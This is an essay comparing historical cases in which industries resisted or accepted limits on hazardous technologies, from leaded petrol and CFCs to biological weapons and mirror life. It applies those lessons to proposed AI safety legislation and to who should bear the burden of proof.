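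So critics needed data to stop the product, and the industry paid for most of the data. Kehoe found lead even in people who lived far from cars and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. But one of his comparison groups, villagers in Mexico, ate from lead-glazed pottery. As leaded petrol spread, it also became harder to find anyone who had not breathed its fumes.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist from outside the field, made the main challenge to this argument. He had needed very clean measurements of lead to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Kehoe had shown that high levels were common, but not that they were natural.

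In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and Ethyl sued. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1976 by five votes to four. The majority held that the agency had to show a significant risk of harm and did not have to wait for proof that the harm had happened. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters, partly because manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans.

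Most people at the 1925 conference had no good evidence about small doses, so it would be unfair to judge them by what scientists learned later. But they could have made sales conditional on research the industry did not control, which would have cost very little compared with what the additive earned.

### Doubt for sale

Kehoe asked for evidence, and other defenders of profitable products have also tried to make the existing evidence look weaker than it was. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The company only had to convince smokers that the safety of cigarettes was still an open question.

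The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell this story at length in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They follow a few American physicists, among them Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. Seitz had directed a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. He also helped found an institute that defended the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme whose scientists later proposed shooting at asteroids.

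Oreskes and Conway think these men acted mainly from political conviction. As Cold War anticommunists, they saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. If that is right, an industry with a lot to lose doesn't always need to buy experts, because it can find some who already agree with it and give them a larger audience.

In 2010 Nicolas Nierenberg and two co-authors disputed the book's treatment of his father, William Nierenberg, who had chaired a cautious 1983 report on climate change. They found that the report reflected what most of its panel believed and that William had not distorted it. Nicolas is not a neutral judge of his father, but he and his co-authors worked from the panel's records. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann argued in a 2013 review that the book credits a handful of contrarians with too much influence over policy. Governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying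 chemicals in 1987 although some of these contrarians disputed the science, and countries where they had little influence have also been slow to cut carbon emissions.

A larger difficulty is telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt. The radiation experts who rejected Gofman and Tamplin's estimates of cancer deaths were probably right, even though the nuclear industry welcomed their conclusion. A financial interest behind a claim is a reason to check the claim against the data.

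Doubt helps whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof, including people outside industry. A tobacco company benefits from doubt because it can keep selling while the harm is in question. When a reactor's owner has to prove the plant is safe, the plant's opponents benefit from doubt, and they may be the ones who ask for another study.

### Where AI law stands in December 2026

Companies mostly release AI models without needing anyone's approval. Licensing might have changed that, and OpenAI once openly advocated it for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Lawmakers have since moved towards requiring developers to write and publish their own safety plans, as the state laws in New York and California do.

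The European Union's AI Act does not require approval before release either. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer needs good arguments to escape that label. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself, ordering changes, and restricting models or withdrawing them from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must show that it has done its safety work, but the Commission must find grounds for withdrawing a model.

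Members of the US Congress have made three main AI proposals, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

| | What the developer must do | What keeps a model off the market |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish its assessment of the risks and face outside verification | The government decides that the model is too dangerous |
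| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | The developer fails to obtain approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Meet government safety standards and admit government testers | The model fails the standards, or the government finds an emergency |

The FRONTIER Act puts most of the burden on the government. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Trahan has since revised it without him. The July version would make developers publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks no later than its release, with fines up to $1 million per violation per day (summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would also license private organisations to check the largest developers. Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of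 verification, says the bill held both sides to one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". That resembles the standard for reactors, but a reactor's owner has to meet it before starting the plant. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on developers, since they could not sell a model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would write into law what the Trump administration already does in practice. A White House task force has also told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Informal approval can work quickly, but a company can't easily appeal a decision, and a president can drop the process without Congress.

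The draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would split the burden of proof between companies and the government. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy, the only Republican of the three, as saying companies should be able "to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models before even the companies' own employees use them. The government would then have its own evidence, which nobody outside the lead industry had for most of Kehoe's career. Developers would also be liable when a model harms outsiders by doing something its makers did not intend.

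Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the government would rely on emergency orders, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During that time, the government would have to prove danger, as it does under the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has been circulating a bill of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and the companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend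 on the result.

Fifty deaths is a low bar for a catastrophe, so "imminent" is the harder part to prove. A model with a 1 percent chance of helping somebody build a biological weapon within two years would be extremely dangerous, but officials might struggle to call the attack imminent. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that it has advocated since June. It also has a reason to distrust wide official discretion, because the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. A strict test protects companies equally from officials who act out of spite and officials who are right but can't yet prove it.

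### Can precaution forbid everything?

People who want developers to prove safety often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its strong form, governments should stop an activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, the former White House regulator, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this advice defeats itself, because stopping an activity can also cause serious harm. Closing a reactor may mean more deaths from coal smoke, and banning a new drug leaves patients with the disease. If a possible serious harm is enough to forbid an option, the principle forbids both running the reactor and closing it.

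Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the dangers. They notice the harm from a new technology more than the harm from doing without it, and they tend to trust nature. Experiments on natural and human-made hazards support both claims.

One reply is that a sensible version of the principle must also apply to precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution should not create a danger that the same version of the principle would tell us to avoid. This rules out replacing a reactor with something just as harmful, but not adding a containment building or imposing a delay whose worst result is a year's lost sales.

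Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, limits the principle to a few cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he suggests choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome only if nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options' worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway. The threat must also be realistic. Frontier AI may meet the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third is much less clear, since many people care a great deal about the new medicines it could help produce, and the death of a patient waiting for one is also irreversible.

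Sunstein himself accepts extra precaution against catastrophes that people could not undo. He compares it to buying an option, because a government that delays a technology can still approve it later but can't reverse a disaster it has allowed. Suppose delaying an AI model for a year of tests would permanently lose $100 billion of benefits. The tests would catch half of all models that would otherwise cause $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of world output. The delay is worth it if the chance that the model is this dangerous is above 0.2 percent. At 1 percent, the tests would prevent $500 billion of damage on average, and at 0.1 percent only $50 billion. But a developer and a critic could look at the same evidence and honestly put the chance on opposite sides of 0.2 percent, and the law would still have to put the burden of proof on one of them.

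## When have beneficiaries accepted limits on a hazardous technology?

A dispute over the burden of proof can end without either side proving its case if the people who profit from a technology accept a limit. In September 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international controls on them after arguing against controls for most of the previous twelve years.

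### DuPont changes sides

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and made the bubbles in plastic foam. They were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

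*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont responded. The company helped pay for research, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a significant threat, and asked Congress to wait two or three years. It also warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers didn't wait, and Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in 1975. Other brands followed, and in 1978 the US government banned most of the remaining CFC sprays.

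These early defeats left DuPont with a less valuable CFC business to defend. American factories could now make far more CFCs than they could sell, so prices stagnated, while European producers kept their aerosol customers. Smith (1998) puts DuPont's CFC sales at about $600 million a year, only 2 percent of the company's total sales.

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which nobody had predicted. The following summer two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. Industry lobbyists expected strict American rules unless companies acted first. DuPont preferred a treaty because it would bind its European rivals as well.

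DuPont could also make money from a limit. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies had the skills to make them. At five times the price, a company could sell 70 percent less and still increase its revenue by half, although its costs would rise too. Most customers would hardly notice the higher price. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18. But no manufacturer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale, so only governments could create the new market.

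The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their CFC production within about a decade. DuPont supported the treaty but opposed going further. In March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". An international panel then found that ozone was already thinning over the United States and Europe. Three weeks after Heckert's statement, DuPont announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

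DuPont got only part of what it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water instead of buying a new solvent. Poorer countries had caused little of the damage, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the switch. Governments also strengthened the treaty to require ending CFC production instead of halving it.

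The treaty has halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Researchers discovered cheating in 2018, when they noticed that the amount of one CFC in the air had stopped falling as expected, and they traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to show that the region's emissions were back to their earlier level by 2019. The UN's weather agency, the WMO, expects the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Leaks of chemicals the treaty still allows as industrial ingredients could delay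 this by up to ten years, according to newer research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

### Were the substitutes ready?

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that the industry already had substitutes. Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had begun to switch before the negotiations. If that is right, the treaty required little change, and its success is weak evidence about technologies that are harder to replace.

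*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes for CFCs. There were few before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Afterward, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent, relative to those on air pollutants with similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. A second method, which weighted these pollutants to match the substitutes more closely, gave smaller increases of 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

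The number of patents climbed gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been keeping an earlier breakthrough secret until the treaty made it valuable, since they would then have rushed to file patents as soon as governments signed. A patent that mentions a chemical is an imperfect measure of progress in replacing CFCs, though, and some of the most cited ones were for asthma inhalers.

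Smith's account of DuPont's spending supports Dugoua. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. Its research spending on them reached its usual level only in 1988, after the treaty, and by 1993 it had invested more than $500 million. But chemists had known about most of the molecules for decades, and one was already in large-scale production. In 1986 the industry already knew roughly which substitutes would work and thought it could finish developing them in about five years.

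Economic models predict that governments will sign only treaties that cost them little, but Dugoua argues that one treaty can reduce the cost of the next. Companies invested in substitutes because governments had promised to halve production, and the companies' progress made a complete ban affordable three years later.

Smith says the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, which contradicts another popular story, that DuPont changed sides because its patents were running out. Luck probably helped too, since President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled officials in his own administration who opposed the treaty.

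### Biologists stop their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. He put the experiment off because colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including some of the method's inventors, publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments.

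As far as anyone knows, everybody complied with the voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The rules called for many experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and prohibited a few others. Lawyers at the meeting warned that a laboratory infection could lead to lawsuits, which seems to have helped persuade those who were undecided.

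The biologists' pause lasted about seven months, and they had good reason to fear stricter limits from government. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of their research at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and members of Congress proposed national laws. Scientists lobbied against the bills and none passed. NIH, which funded much of the research, had turned the Asilomar rules into official guidelines, and from 1978 it relaxed them as evidence of safety built up.

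The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is often a model for scientists who want to govern themselves, as influenza researchers did when they paused their bird flu experiments in 2012. But it took place before anyone had a recombinant DNA business to protect. Genentech, the first big firm to use the technology, started in 1976. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists soon used the same techniques to make them.

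### A weapon the United States did not need

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The Army stood to lose a weapons programme with laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a factory in Arkansas.

The Joint Chiefs were reluctant, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favoured giving up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued to the White House that biological weapons were a cheap way for weaker countries to threaten strong ones, so Americans would gain if everyone came to think of them as useless and shameful. Public anger helped too, after thousands of sheep died in 1968 near an Army site in Utah that tested nerve gas, a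 chemical weapon that many people lumped together with germs.

Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had almost no military value, so giving them up made sense even if the Soviet Union was unlikely to do the same. Some of the weapons program's staff also got new work, because Nixon turned part of Fort Detrick over to cancer research in 1971.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. Soviet biologists had a stake in the expansion. Their field had fallen behind, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, brought in research money by helping to persuade the country's leaders that modern genetics could produce better weapons.

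In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit to the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager in the programme, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were also violating the ban on biological weapons. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet plants and corrected that mistaken belief.

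### Chemical companies ask for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, bans poison gas and sends inspectors into civilian factories. It would affect about 2,000 American companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Yet an association of 193 manufacturers, which held over 90 percent of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, had supported such a treaty for more than a decade. Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, quotes an industry leader who found that senators acted surprised whenever he tried to persuade them to support the treaty.

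The chemical companies were giving up very little, because they sold pesticides, plastics and medicines, not nerve gas, and the treaty let them keep selling those products. The Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* explains that they took part in the negotiations to protect trade secrets that inspectors might see. Their reputation was also at stake, because Iraq had made the gas it used in the 1980s partly from chemicals bought in the West.

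EarthAction's *Chemical Weapons Convention (U.S. Alert)* (1997) pointed out that countries outside the treaty would face trade restrictions, and the industry estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* also treated exports as the industry's motive, but took a more hostile view, suggesting that companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran.

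Ratification was difficult despite industry support. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed and five days before the treaty took effect. Congress then let the president refuse an inspection on security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. By July 2023, countries had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Inspections have made cheating harder, but Syria used chlorine as a weapon after joining the treaty, and in 2018 Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

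### Mirror life

The proteins in living things are built from "left-handed" molecules, and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against ever making one. According to Chemistry World, the group included two Nobel prize winners and the geneticist Craig Venter, and thought such a microbe was at least a decade away.

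Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists people, animals and plants among the possible victims. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one critic thought the warning said too little about how the immune system might adapt and which existing drugs might work.

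According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life signed the warning. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project. These researchers lost a chance to do something remarkable, but the field was small and had little funding.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees two reasons why mirror life could be easier to restrain than nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and building one appears to offer few benefits. Mirror molecules are more useful. According to BBC Science Focus, they could make good drugs because they last longer in the body than ordinary molecules. Chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, although such a cell might eventually make them more cheaply.

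Warnings about mirror life have increased faster than rules against it. Scientists at a 2025 conference named after Asilomar said nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk, and a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed there had been no immediate moratorium. In July 2026 the United States stopped federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But no government had passed a law against the research by September, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was right at this stage.

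Deciding which steps towards a mirror organism to limit is harder than ruling out the organism itself. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible steps towards a mirror cell. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already built several basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA or RNA. People who develop mirror drugs may want some of the same parts. Scientists gave up little by forgoing an organism that nobody could make, but a limit on the parts would have to overcome opposition from people with a stake in them.

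### Asbestos and strawberries

Asbestos companies resisted limits for much longer. By 1930 British government researchers had shown that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs, and by the 1950s there was good evidence that it caused lung cancer. In 1935 the president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The companies funded research on condition that they could control what was published. American asbestos consumption kept growing until 1973.

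Asbestos was profitable, and the workers it harmed usually fell ill decades after the sale. These were bigger obstacles to limiting its use than a lack of substitutes. Glass fibre could replace it in much insulation, and Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, sold both.

Lawsuits eventually changed the asbestos companies' calculations. In 1973 a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn insulation workers, and in 1982 Johns-Manville sought bankruptcy protection from about 16,500 claims. By the time the Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban nearly all asbestos in 1989, American use had already fallen by more than 90 percent. A court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine asbestos, and a few countries have repeatedly blocked a treaty listing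 that would only require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent.

Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil but also destroys ozone, is a closer comparison with CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol failed to end its use on schedule. In 1997 governments agreed that rich countries would stop using it by 2005. American strawberry growers and other farmers said the alternatives worked less well. The US government obtained exemptions that allowed more than a third of the country's former use in 2005, and the last exemptions for growing crops ended only in 2016. CFCs had been a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator, but a grower without methyl bromide could lose much of a harvest, so users as well as manufacturers organised to defend it.

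### Which conditions recur?

The table compares these cases by seven conditions that might make restraint easier. "Partly" covers a good deal of judgement.

| Case | Substitute exists | Rivals bound too | Low military value | Few must agree | Anger or liability | Breaches detectable | Before large investments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
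| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Held, then eased |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Held |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly held |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Held so far |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | Broken in secret |
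| Asbestos, 1930s to 1960s | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Resisted |
| Methyl bromide, 1997 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | A decade late |

All five successes had at least a partial substitute, but so did the three failures, so a substitute may help without being enough. Military value was at least partly low in every success. High military value seems to explain the Soviet failure, but it can't explain the failures with asbestos and strawberries. Public anger or the threat of lawsuits best distinguishes the successes from the failures. It was present in four of the successes and came too late or not at all in the failures. The exception among the successes is mirror life, which angered hardly anyone outside science.

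Other conditions matter less than expected. Nixon renounced biological weapons without binding the Soviet Union or being able to check what it was doing. The ban on chemical weapons involved many countries and companies. CFCs were already a large, mature business when governments limited them, so limits are sometimes possible even after an industry has invested.

The clearest similarity among the successes is that the limit took little from the people who accepted it. DuPont gave up a weak business that brought in 2 percent of its sales, and American generals gave up a weapon they hardly needed. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a limit took little from people is that they accepted it. DuPont's accounts and the military reviews are better evidence because they can be checked separately from the decision.

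Eight cases can't show which conditions matter. Seven conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations never appear. A condition could also appear in every success by chance. If each condition were present in half of all disputes and had no effect, a particular one would appear in all five successes only 1 time in 32, but the chance that at least one of the seven would do so is about 20 percent. The cases also influenced one another, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. Adding the 1963 test ban, the bird flu pause and leaded petrol would bring the total to only eleven.

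Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. He has gathered about 160 candidate cases, though many still need much more analysis. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a similar argument in a 2022 essay about slowing down AI, with examples such as human cloning.

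The main difficulty with such lists is telling technologies that people held back from those that failed for other reasons. Electric cars lost to petrol cars a century ago largely because their batteries were poor, without anyone holding them back. A technology belongs on the list only if somebody could have built or used it, had a reason to, and chose not to. Even a strict list would show only that restraint is possible. To estimate how often it works, researchers would also need to count the cases where people tried to limit a technology and failed.

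### Gain-of-function research and frontier AI

| Condition | Gain-of-function research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute exists | Safer methods can answer some questions | Narrower models can do some jobs |
| Rivals bound too | No | No |
| Low military value | Mostly, although the Soviet Union thought otherwise | No |
| Few must agree | Few laboratories do the riskiest work | Few companies, but rival governments |
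| Anger or liability | Strong since Covid-19 | Strong over data centers, weaker over catastrophe |
| Breaches detectable | Rarely, if the work is secret | Large data centers are visible, software changes are not |
| Before large investments | Too late for the field, not for many experiments | Too late for present models, not for later ones |

Gain-of-function research meets more of the conditions. The public is angry, the military value is mostly low, and the US government can stop much of the work by refusing to fund it. According to 虎嗅网, the government's July 2026 policy also bans federal funding for bringing back extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 influenza virus, and for researchers in China and some other countries. But the ban doesn't stop those researchers from working in their own countries without American money.

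Nixon could ignore that problem because nuclear weapons deterred a Soviet attack whatever the Soviet Union kept in its laboratories. But deterrence does not prevent accidents in foreign laboratories. If American teams ran five of the 14 laboratories that were altering bird flu viruses in 2017, and all 14 were equally safe, closing the American ones would have removed only about a third of the worldwide risk of an accident.

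The beneficiaries of frontier AI look much less likely to accept limits. The armed forces want the technology, no treaty limits its development, and the leading companies have far more to lose than DuPont did. A strict limit on powerful models would threaten nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business. Google and Microsoft are closer to DuPont's position because they have other products, but they expect AI to improve most of them.

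Companies and governments might still accept narrower limits. Mirror life was easy to give up partly because scientists could separate it from the mirror molecules that people wanted. No AI company makes much money from helping customers build biological weapons, so a ban on models that do this would threaten little revenue. But the ban would be hard to enforce without also limiting what ordinary biologists, who are paying customers, can ask. Limits on systems that nobody has built yet may also cost companies less than limits on existing ones, but only until companies have spent the money to build them.

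## Can it help safety that someone profits from the technology?

A limit that loses an AI company money usually also takes something from its users, because the company earns its money by selling what they want. Deflecting an asteroid deprives nobody of anything useful, but restricting a useful technology may leave patients without a medicine or homes without cheap power. A government should therefore want stronger evidence before restricting such a technology than before buying a telescope to look for asteroids. Profits can also help pay for safety, since a government can tax, sue or license the company that earns them.

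### Old dangers that escape attention

In the 1980s the lawyer Peter Huber argued that Americans feared the wrong things. Gillette and Krier (1990) summarize his argument in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* before answering it. Huber used the term "public risks" for dangers that come from centralized or mass production, affect many people and are mostly beyond any one person's control, such as those from nuclear plants, vaccines and chemical additives. "Private risks" were natural dangers, such as disease, and familiar ones, such as those from cars and wood stoves.

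Huber thought public risks were generally safer than private ones, and new technologies generally safer than old ones. Flying is safer than driving, and getting vaccinated is safer than not getting vaccinated, despite the side effects. Yet new technologies have to pass tests that older ones never did. If the tests make a new technology too expensive, people keep using the more dangerous thing it would have replaced.

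Suppose an old technology kills 50 people a year, and a new one could do the same work while killing 10. A safety rule cuts the new technology's deaths to 5 but raises its price so much that a quarter of the customers stay with the old one. About 16 people a year then die, compared with 10 without the rule. If only one customer in twenty stays with the old one, about 7 die and the rule saves lives. Huber's argument therefore depends on how many customers a rule drives away and how dangerous the alternative is.

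The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky added that wealth protects people. An article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky for the economics website Econlib cites Huber's calculation that a 15 percent rise in income does about as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of money, because good health also helps people earn more. And the worker doesn't get this protection if the income from a new technology goes to somebody else.

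Wildavsky also doubted that governments could predict most dangers well enough to prevent them. He preferred resilience, building up the wealth, knowledge and organisation to recover from whatever goes wrong. This is good advice for accidents people can recover from. But Gillette and Krier point out that some modern technologies could do permanent damage, in which case learning from the accident would come too late to help.

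CFCs show how Huber's rule can mislead. They replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison people, and for more than forty years they looked like a clear improvement. But they also damaged the ozone layer, a kind of harm nobody had thought to include in the comparison.

### Victims who never sue

Gillette and Krier accept that avoiding risk has costs, but they disagree with Huber about who is likely to get the balance right. A company reduces a danger when it gains by doing so, which may happen if well-informed customers or workers can go elsewhere. But the harm from a new technology often comes late, is spread thinly over many people, or is unlikely to happen at all. At a 10 percent interest rate, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million in twenty years is equivalent to a loss of only about $150,000 today, and the manager who decides whether to prevent it will probably have left by then.

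Managers also get little credit for disasters that don't happen. Gillette and Krier imagine a manager who can either earn an almost certain $1 million or remove a 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss. The two are worth the same on average, but the manager can show only the profit to the board. Politicians who pay for disaster prevention have a similar problem with voters.

Huber wanted courts to defer to expert agencies, because juries see the people a technology has hurt but not the people it has saved. But juries don't see most of the people it has hurt either, because most never sue. If a product does $100 of harm to each of a million people, hardly any of them will hire a lawyer. Even if one in ten sued and sympathetic juries awarded them double their losses, the company would pay for only a fifth of the harm it had done. Gillette and Krier therefore think courts may manage such risks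 better than Huber supposed.

Gillette and Krier are no more confident in agencies, and conclude that people who wanted to hand these decisions to experts had "utterly failed to carry a reasonable burden of proof". An agency can act without waiting for a victim to sue, but it hears regularly from the industry and rarely from scattered victims. They do allow that regulation may work better than lawsuits when a company could never pay for all the harm it might cause, an exception that covers most catastrophes.

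Huber distrusted companies as witnesses too, since they would claim benefits whether or not there were any. Gillette and Krier reply that a company on trial has good reason to collect real evidence of the benefits, which a court can then examine. That evidence costs money to collect, and the future patients who might benefit from a medicine won't pay for it.

### Sending the bill to the owner

Taxpayers fund the search for asteroids because there is nobody else to charge. American reactor owners, by contrast, pay fees that cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. They also pay for a second set of inspectors and buy their own insurance, although a cap on liability weakens the insurance's effect.

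Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had found that meeting the government's rules was not enough to make plants safe. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Teams that include staff from other utilities visit each plant, compare it with standards that are often stricter than the legal ones, and give it a score. A poor score can raise the plant's insurance costs. If a utility won't fix a serious problem, INPO can complain to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

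The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a book about INPO, suggests why utilities accept this. After Three Mile Island, they knew that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. They would also have to help pay for an accident at another utility's plant, through the industry's accident fund. Most utilities had a local monopoly at the time, so they lost few customers by telling one another about their mistakes.

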